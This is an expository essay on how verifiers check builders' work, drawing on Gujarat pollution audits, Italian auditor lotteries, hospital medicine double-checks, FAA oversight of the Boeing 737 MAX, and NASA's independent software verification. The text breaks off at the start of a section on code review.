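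Extra inspections by the regulator seem to have had less effect. In a report to the study's funder, Duflo and colleagues describe a parallel experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more factories for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

### How a one-in-five recheck changes the sums

The repeat readings were a check on the verifier. A simple calculation shows why they could work even though they covered only one in five audits.

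The researchers estimated that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit. Suppose an auditor skips them and invents the readings, and a recheck always exposes this. Without rechecks, the auditor gains 26,000 rupees. With a 20% chance of a recheck, the expected gain is

26,000 − 0.2 × L,

where L is what the auditor loses if caught. If that is only the fee of 45,000, the expected loss is 9,000 and cheating still gains 17,000 on average. If the auditor also loses future work, and the total loss is 200,000, the expected loss is 40,000 and cheating costs 14,000 on average. The break-even loss is 130,000, five times the gain. In general, if the chance of a recheck is q, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by q.

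A factory can still offer a bribe, but in the example with a loss of 200,000 rupees, the bribe would have to exceed 14,000 rupees to make the false report worthwhile. Under random assignment, the factory also can't promise to rehire the auditor next year.

Rechecking one audit in five will usually miss a single false report, but it will almost always include at least one from a team that habitually invents readings. A team could audit up to 15 factories a year. If it invented the readings at all 15, its chance of escaping every recheck would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

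Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. The accuracy bonus therefore used an average over many readings. An auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the 26,000 saved by not measuring. On these figures, the bonus alone would not have made honest work more profitable, so the fear of losing future work probably mattered too. In the first year the scheme set no penalty for inaccuracy, although auditors may have expected the Board to drop them for it.

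Somebody also has to keep the recheckers honest. The colleges that did the rechecking never audited these factories themselves, so they were not competing for the work. But Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Four changes in one package

Every part of the new scheme applied to every factory in it, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers argue that each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Rechecks would be weak if factories could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep getting business. And a randomly assigned auditor still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

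The evidence on the separate parts of the scheme is weaker. Auditors in the new scheme reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms with a recently rechecked client also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

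A pollution reading is also unusually easy to repeat, because another team can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Nobody can check an auditor's judgement that a company's pension assumptions are reasonable in this way, because a second auditor would only provide a second opinion. Frequent reassignment would also be a drawback where the verifier needs a long time to learn the client's business. For company accounts, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better.

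### What Gujarat adopted, and a lottery for auditors in Italy

Gujarat adopted only part of the scheme. The Board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor the Board can choose them, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Factories still pay the auditors, but the fee is fixed.

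Gujarat did not adopt the rechecks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the Board had adopted the workable suggestions and left the rest for later. The experiment's results therefore may not hold for the scheme as Gujarat runs it because, by the researchers' own reasoning, an auditor who faces no recheck can collect the fee without doing the work.

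India's national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since also written random assignment into the country's Environment Audit Rules, but left the size of the audit fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails.

Italy offers evidence on random assignment without the other changes made in Gujarat. In practice, Italian mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a lottery but left the pay rules unchanged, and each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that had yet to switch. Debt repayments rose by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because towns collected more property tax. The share of auditors living in the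 town they audited fell from 31% before the reform to less than 1% afterwards.

So choosing the verifier at random can help even without bonuses or a new source of pay. But the study measures the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Italy's National Court of Auditors also reviewed these reports before and after the reform, so the auditors never worked entirely unchecked.

In Italy, unlike in Gujarat, the results depended on who did the auditing. In small towns, most of the improvement came where the lottery drew an auditor new to municipal work. Large towns also improved, though they could draw only auditors with municipal experience, so newcomers cannot explain the whole effect. In a later version of the study, Vannutelli also found larger effects where the auditors had more expertise. A lottery can remove a captured auditor, but it can also replace an auditor who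 knows the town with one who doesn't. In 2019, Italy's larger towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit boards.

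## Medicines in a children's hospital: double-checks that were rarely independent

Factories in Gujarat had reason to want a lenient auditor, but no nurse gains from giving a child the wrong dose. The main danger on a hospital ward is honest error, and many hospitals guard against it by having a second nurse check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The nurse who prepares the dose is the builder and the nurse who checks it is the verifier. (A second nurse also deters theft of drugs such as opioids, but for that she mainly has to be present.)

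A 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney had a detailed written rule for these checks. It covered all medicines apart from a list of exceptions. With the first nurse present, the second nurse had to:

1. read the doctor's order and see when the child last had the drug;
2. work out the right dose for the child's weight;
3. check the drug itself and any liquid used to dilute it;
4. check the amount in the syringe or the number of tablets;
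5. confirm that this was the right child.

The two nurses were not to tell each other anything about the medicine before or during the check, so the second nurse had to reach her own answer.

### A slip by a factor of ten

Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and the doctor orders 0.1 milligrams of a painkiller per kilogram, which comes to 1.2 milligrams. The vial holds 10 milligrams in each millilitre, so the right volume is 1.2 ÷ 10, or 0.12 millilitres. The first nurse misplaces the decimal point and draws up 1.2 millilitres, ten times too much.

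In a primed check, a nurse holds up the syringe and tells her colleague that it contains the 1.2 of painkiller the child needs. The colleague works out 1.2 from the order, sees 1.2 on the syringe and agrees, without noticing that the dose is in milligrams and the syringe is marked in millilitres. In an independent check, the colleague works from the order, the child's weight and the vial, gets 0.12 millilitres, and only then looks at the syringe. This can catch the error even if she is no better at arithmetic than the first nurse, because two people working separately rarely misplace the same decimal point.

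*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, explains the limits of this protection. If a badly designed label or an unclear order caused the first nurse's error, the second nurse sees the same label or order and may well make the same mistake, even if nobody has told her what to expect.

### What the nurses did

In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues examined how nurses at the Sydney hospital followed the rule. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it, but did not see the patients' charts. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the records with the charts to find errors.

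| | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Doses with an error, if double-checked | 72% | 29% |
| Doses with an error, if not | 71% | 37% |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

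The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from wrong timing. The odds of an error are the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that double-checked doses had the same odds of an error as the others. For mandatory checks, the interval includes 1, so the study found no significant link between checking and errors. It also found no significant link between checking and the potential severity of errors.

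This result is weaker evidence against mandatory checks than it first appears. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise. If 71% of unchecked doses contain an error, the interval is consistent with a rate from about 61% to 75% for checked ones. Nurses may also have skipped the check mostly when a dose looked simple, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

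The study also cannot show that independent checks fail, because almost none took place. The researchers had to analyse the 36 independent checks together with the primed ones. At the usual error rate, 36 doses would contain about 26 errors, and that number could easily be five higher or lower by chance. The study tested the check as nurses actually performed it. The nurses knew that someone was watching, so independent checks may be even rarer on an ordinary day.

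Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so the checks used around 133 nurse-hours daily and cost about A$2.7 million a year. These figures exclude the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague.

### Why voluntary checks went with fewer errors

When nurses could choose whether to ask for a check, the checked doses had fewer errors than the unchecked ones. Independence cannot explain the difference, because only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent.

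Choosing to ask for a check may matter because a nurse who asks will often have a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something definite to look for. Two findings fit this explanation. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, and the largest difference between checked and unchecked doses was in wrong amounts, which occurred in 17 of every 100 checked doses and 29 of every 100 unchecked ones.

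But the comparison may also be misleading, because nurses asked for checks more often when they weren't multitasking, and undistracted nurses make fewer mistakes anyway. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but conscientiousness is hard to measure, and a conscientious nurse may both ask for more checks and prepare doses more carefully. The medicines with optional checks were also lower-risk ones, such as skin creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, so the result doesn't establish that voluntary checks would be safe for riskier drugs.

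### Trials of independent checks

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to double-check or single-check medicines for a simulated patient with sepsis. The researchers had planted two errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group. Every double-checking pair noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check group.

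So the second nurse helped catch both errors, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes two tasks that hospitals call double-checking: comparing a vial with an order, which takes attention, and judging whether a dose makes sense, which takes critical thinking. A nurse who only matches the syringe to the order will approve a wrong dose if the order itself is wrong.

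Westbrook's group published its own simulation in March 2026. In 41 sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, and each pair single-checked some sets of medicines and independently double-checked others. The nurses found 66% of the planted errors when single-checking and 78% when double-checking.

A nurse alone missed 34% of the errors, and pairs missed 22%. That improvement is much smaller than two independent checkers should achieve, since both would miss only 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%. If each nurse had worked as carefully in a pair as alone, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses.

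Nurses worked less carefully in pairs, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. The first checker in a pair found fewer errors than a nurse working alone. The tendency was strongest among nurses with less than five years' experience, and for them a second check brought no significant improvement (67% of errors found in pairs, against 73% alone). Experienced nurses improved from 63% alone to 82% in pairs. In the opinion article *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure appears to describe each nurse separately, since the pairs together found more.

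None of these trials compared independent checks with primed ones. The best evidence among people comes from breast cancer screening, where two specialists read each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In England the computer system can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the results for 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed in 39% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33% if it was visible. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, seeing that decision made almost no difference to how often the second disagreed.

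Seeing the first reader's decision thus made second readers more likely to agree with an alarm, including a false one. The English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, so a doubtful case can miss that extra review if the second reader agrees with the first. However, the share of women found to have cancer was nearly the same, at 0.88% with hidden decisions and 0.86% with visible ones. Some of the difference in recalls also came from the centres themselves. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women during the periods when their decisions were hidden from second readers.

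A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe found a clearer effect in a programme without a third reader. Screening missed 17% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, and 24% when they could. Hiding the decision also led to more biopsies that found no cancer.

Hiding an answer is easy in screening, because the software can do it and the second reader can look at the X-ray hours later. On a ward, the first nurse is standing there with the syringe. (AI code reviewers can be primed too, if they see the conversation in which the code was written.)

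### How the check became a routine

Hospital staff interviewed for *Double checking medicines* named four causes of poor checks: deference to authority, a reduced sense of responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. Later studies have found evidence of all four.

Lack of time most affects the steps that need the most thought. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed ten studies of why nurses do or skip the check and four of attempts to increase double-checking. In one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps more than 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation, where decimal-point errors occur, only 30% of the time.

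Training nurses to double-check doses doesn't ensure that a colleague is free to do the check. Observers at a neonatal unit in Malaysia found that nurses had a colleague check the calculation for 79% of doses. The unit then gave its staff lectures, posters and a written procedure, but a year later the figure was 5%. The unit's researchers blamed a shortage of available colleagues and nurses' reluctance to interrupt those who were busy.

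Junior nurses told researchers that they hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check, for fear of annoying them or seeming to doubt their skill. Deference could also affect the check itself. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses correctly suspected an error until a more experienced partner talked them out of it. Something similar seems to happen in breast cancer screening. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in north-east Scotland agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The study couldn't establish which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and it found no effect on the number of cancers detected.

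When two people share a check, each may trust that the other has looked, which can cancel the benefit of having two people. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier experiments in which people monitored an automated chemical plant. They checked less in pairs than alone, and in one experiment the two together checked no more of the system's decisions than one person did. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews such evidence from aviation and the chemical industry and reports no improvement in error detection when two people did the checking.

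Nurses can also check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error.

Many hospitals don't explain what an independent check requires. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers the policies of 82 English hospital organisations. Of these, 63% required independence, but only 26% gave further detail on how to do the check or why independence matters. One medication safety officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" Clearer wording would not be enough, though. The Sydney policy had a flow chart, and several pages of explanation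 would have made little difference to a nurse with no time.

Hospital records don't show whether a check was independent, because a signature looks the same after a primed check as after an independent one. A large Chinese hospital used inspections and nursing records to report that its staff carried out 100% of required independent checks. The Sydney hospital would have scored over 93% on a similar count of completed checks.

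### Fewer checks or better ones

Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring routine double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites the cost of double-checks and a study of a US children's intensive-care unit, where Leah Konwinski and colleagues followed a switch from double to single checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses, they found no significant change in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. But an error is reported only if somebody notices it, and a second nurse is one of the people who might. Deaths and length of stay depend on so much else that a modest rise in errors might not show up in either.

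ISMP defends independent checks, but only for selected high-risk drugs and tasks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* responds to *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, which reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence of a benefit. Only three of those studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, so a poor average result may partly reflect poor checks. Westbrook would reply that nurses in her simulation overwhelmingly called independent checks unworkable on a busy ward. Both sides agree that hospitals require too many double-checks, but they disagree about whether a hospital that required fewer could get nurses to do the remaining ones properly.

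Some evidence suggests that better-designed double-checks can catch more errors. An American children's hospital introduced a two-person check for programming the pumps that deliver drugs during scans, and built it into the pause that staff already took before each procedure. Compliance rose from zero to 90%, and the second person caught four programming errors before they reached a child. Specific instructions also help. In a simulation cited by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), nurses doing the second check caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity.

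In *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to replace routine double-checks with a careful single check in six British NHS hospital services, to prepare for a randomised trial. New and temporary staff will still be able to ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation.

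## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the builder's account

Designing an airliner takes thousands of engineers several years, so a regulator cannot check the design by redoing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new aircraft design in the United States, therefore has the manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking. Boeing built the 737 MAX and the FAA was responsible for verifying it, but Boeing employed most of the people who checked its work for the FAA.

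The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the FAA's engineers had not known how powerful that software was.

### Why the FAA delegates

The manufacturer must show that a design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. US law lets the FAA delegate many of these findings, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Most other regulators delegate too, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

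The FAA relied on Boeing partly because it had far fewer staff. The panel counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, 24 of them engineers. Boeing's unit of delegated checkers had about 1,500 people, roughly 60 for each FAA engineer. The FAA also relied on Boeing because an engineer who has spent years on one flight-control computer knows it better than a government official who sees it occasionally.

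*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a change in who chose the engineers that checked Boeing's work. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A programme created in 2005 let the FAA authorise a whole company instead, and an experienced company such as Boeing could then choose and manage its own checkers. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the checkers and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists many routine questions, but they also heard less from the checkers.

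The FAA was meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work so that it could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts without a command from the pilots.

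Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns, which test pilots fly but which hardly ever happen on passenger flights. The software could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was turning hard and its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high.

Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees, about four times the earlier limit. A slow aircraft isn't turning hard, so Boeing also stopped requiring a hard turn for MCAS to activate. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set off MCAS by itself, although the aircraft carried two. If the pilots corrected the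 stabiliser and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

### What the safety analysis assumed

Engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, depending on how severe its effect would be. A single fault must never be able to cause a catastrophic failure, but it may be allowed to cause a hazardous one if such failures are rare enough. The rating therefore determined whether MCAS could rely on one sensor.

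Boeing rated an unwanted activation no worse than hazardous, which meant that its probability had to be at most one in ten million per flight hour. Its analysis assumed a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the part of its flight range where the failure was hazardous. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours, because

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard use of FAA guidance that, in its view, was meant for choosing test flights.

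The rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react in four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which the pilots could easily overcome. If they did not respond, it would reach the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

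A pilot in an airliner would also face more distractions than this analysis allowed for. A false angle-of-attack reading can set off a stall warning and make the speed and altitude displays disagree while MCAS is moving the stabiliser. Boeing did not select MCAS for extra study of how crews would cope, so nobody designed tests for it.

### What the regulators heard

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system that also moved the stabiliser. One of the delegated checkers agreed to the plan.

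Boeing told the House Committee that it had hidden nothing, since its staff had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had called it new. Even if that is true, knowing that MCAS existed would not have told the FAA how far it could move the stabiliser. The certification plans and some of the safety documents still described the high-speed version after Boeing had extended it. Other details were scattered across revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late for it to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

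In March 2016 Boeing also asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not understand the software well enough to object.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. Indonesian investigators later found that it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut electrical power to the stabiliser. This allowed them to land safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention that they had used the cutoff switches. The next morning, a different crew counteracted MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people.

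The FAA responded with an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser but did not mention MCAS. Boeing named the software in a message to airlines three days later. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, expecting pilots who knew the procedure to manage until it was ready.

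On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

The Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. US investigators argued that Ethiopia's final report said too little about its own crew. But a certifier is supposed to allow for occasional mistakes by pilots and mechanics. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among the faults that Boeing had to correct. It had also decided that evaluating the new MCAS required a separate team of experts, whose work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical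 Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

### Pressure on the delegated checkers

Boeing paid and supervised the people who were supposed to act for the FAA. In a November 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated checkers who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA demanded corrective action based on its own interviews with them. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the House Committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

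It is harder to show that pressure caused the failure over MCAS. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, one delegated checker asked what would happen if the software activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question and decided that the behaviour broke no requirement. Another checker asked about faulty sensor data, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern. Several checkers knew about the ten-second simulator result. None of this reached the FAA. The committee says this was mostly because no rule required the checkers to pass it on and they took a narrow view of their job. Fear may have encouraged that view, but the survey can't show whether it did in these cases.

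The FAA's own staff also felt pressure. In a survey that ended in early 2020, 56% of respondents in its aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables.

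### Information that never reached the FAA

The evidence for missing information is stronger because it concerns MCAS directly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The panel believed that if the engineers had known, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

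That judgement was made after two crashes, when everybody knew where to look. But the FAA wouldn't have needed much foresight to look there earlier, since using the stabiliser in this way was new and the agency was supposed to examine new features itself.

Some of the gap in the FAA's knowledge was deliberate. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. Much of the rest came from paperwork that nobody had organised for an outsider to read. In a review after the first crash, the FAA found that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment.

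### Too little expertise to ask

A verifier that notices a gap can ask for what is missing. An FAA engineer could ask what would happen if MCAS's sensor failed, or how Boeing knew that pilots would respond in four seconds, without being able to write the MCAS software. But the engineer had to know enough about flight controls to see that these questions mattered.

Few people at the FAA were well placed to check Boeing's account. The agency's Boeing office assigned two technical staff to each aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with little experience of certification. The agency also had very few specialists in how people and machines work together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said only that the office "may" have lacked capacity and depth, because it could not establish how experienced all the engineers were. It also suggested that the engineers might have lacked insight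 because they had been so little involved. If so, delegating work to Boeing had weakened the understanding the FAA needed to supervise that work.

The four-second assumption is better evidence that the FAA lacked expertise, because Boeing had not hidden it. It matched the FAA's guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a problem and three to react. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel found no studies that supported the guidance, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times. The builder and the verifier therefore shared an error that came from the specification, and a better-informed FAA could have found it without Boeing's help.

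An earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787, is another example. Regulators grounded the fleet after two of its batteries caught fire or overheated in January 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

For MCAS, missing information is the best-supported of the three explanations. Lack of expertise helps explain why the FAA didn't look for that information. The delegated checkers did face pressure, but its role in this failure is the least certain.

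### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can point out that US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while carrying billions of people in aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify. By FAA figures, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Moving that work to government staff would require hiring many specialists from the same small pool that manufacturers draw on, and some of their knowledge would soon be out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that extensive delegation is not unsafe in itself if the regulator stays engaged.

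The MCAS case partly supports this view, because Boeing's delegated checkers did ask about repeated activation and faulty sensors. An outside inspector might not have known enough to ask. The system failed because their questions went no further than Boeing, which had a deadline.

But delegation was not necessarily responsible for the safety record, since better engines, training and air traffic control also made flying safer, and many of the aircraft dated from before the 2005 programme. In a report the month before the MAX's approval, unions representing FAA staff objected to plans to replace early checks with audits after certification. They argued that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own work correctly, and that later audits would probably miss unsafe features in aircraft already carrying passengers.

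### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but addressed each of these weaknesses:

- **Pressure.** The FAA must approve each person whom a company selects as a delegated checker. Managers who interfere with a checker's work face fines, and checkers may speak to the FAA directly.
- **Information.** Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and must report later changes to them.
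- **Expertise.** The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The Act also provided money for specialist staff and training.

The checkers still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel set up under the Act to examine Boeing reported in 2024 that the company had reorganised the checkers' unit in ways that gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against them. But the panel found that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs.

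The Act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a modern system for ranking and displaying warnings. Two versions of the MAX missed it, and Congress exempted them in return for other improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data that would help expose a faulty sensor. The FAA approved the last of the two, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which triggered the new requirements for the whole MAX fleet, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

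Boeing has kept its authority over designs throughout, although the FAA has renewed it for three years at a time instead of five, most recently in 2025. The FAA took away Boeing's separate right to certify that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns certifying aircraft from September 2025, and that Boeing regained the right to certify every aircraft of both types in July 2026.

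The FAA justified this by saying that its inspectors and Boeing's had been reaching similar findings. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two groups certified different aircraft in alternate weeks, and both could have missed the same kind of fault. Government inspection doesn't guarantee that faults are caught either. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX because Boeing had left out four bolts, even though the FAA was certifying every new MAX when that aircraft left the factory.

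### NASA's separate verifier

NASA also depends on complex software that contractors write, but it keeps a separate organisation to examine the most critical parts. It set up its Independent Verification and Validation programme in 1993, after recommendations from the commission on the 1986 Challenger accident and the National Research Council. The programme is based in Fairmont, West Virginia, away from the centres that run most missions.

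NASA's safety office pays for the programme from a central budget, which makes it financially independent of the projects it examines. Around 2020 Congress was setting aside about $39 million a year for it. The programme's analysts choose their own methods and report to the safety office as well as to the project. They don't approve the software, though, and a project can accept a risk that the analysts have identified.

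The budget covers only a small part of NASA's software. The agency's current rules, from 2022, require independent verification for its highest-priority missions, including crewed ones, and let the head of safety add others. Within a mission, analysts score each software function by how bad a failure would be and how likely the software is to contain a fault. They spend most of their time on functions that score high on both. Such scoring would have helped with MCAS only if someone had rescored MCAS after Boeing quadrupled its power.

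The best-known argument for the cost is that mistakes are cheaper to correct early. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004), by Jonette Stecklein and colleagues at NASA, compared correction costs across projects. If correcting a mistaken requirement costs 1 unit while engineers are still writing the requirements, it costs 21 to 78 units during final testing and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. On those figures, a verifier can pay for itself by finding a few faults early. But the programme's value depends on how many faults it finds that the project's own engineers would have missed, which the figures don't show. Measuring that would mean building the same spacecraft software with and without the verifier, which nobody can afford to do.

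Having a separate verifier also doesn't ensure that enough people look in the right place. In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight because its clock was wrong by 11 hours. Engineers then found a second software fault, which could have damaged the capsule on its return, and corrected it while Starliner was still in orbit. NASA managers later acknowledged that they had probably assigned too few people to oversee Boeing's software. They had watched SpaceX, the newer contractor, more closely because they were familiar with Boeing's methods.

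## Human code review and the xz backdoor

A regulator can examine an aircraft design in depth before approving it, but most software changes too often for that. In the mid-2010s, Google's programmers made about 20,000 changes to the company's code every working day. A colleague of the author normally read and approved each change before it took effect, a practice called code review. The author is the builder and the colleague is the verifier, though they may swap roles later the same day.

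### From submission to approval

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe the steps at Google. Many other companies and open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, do something similar:

1. The author edits a copy of the code. A review tool shows the old and new versions side by side, in what programmers call a diff.
2. Automatic tools run tests and look for common mistakes.
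3. The author sends the change to one or more reviewers.
4. The reviewers attach comments to particular lines, and the author answers them or edits the code.
5. A reviewer approves the change, often with the letters LGTM ("looks good to me"), and the author adds it to the shared code.

At Google, someone responsible for the affected code has to approve a change, and someone has to confirm that it follows the company's conventions. One reviewer can usually do both.

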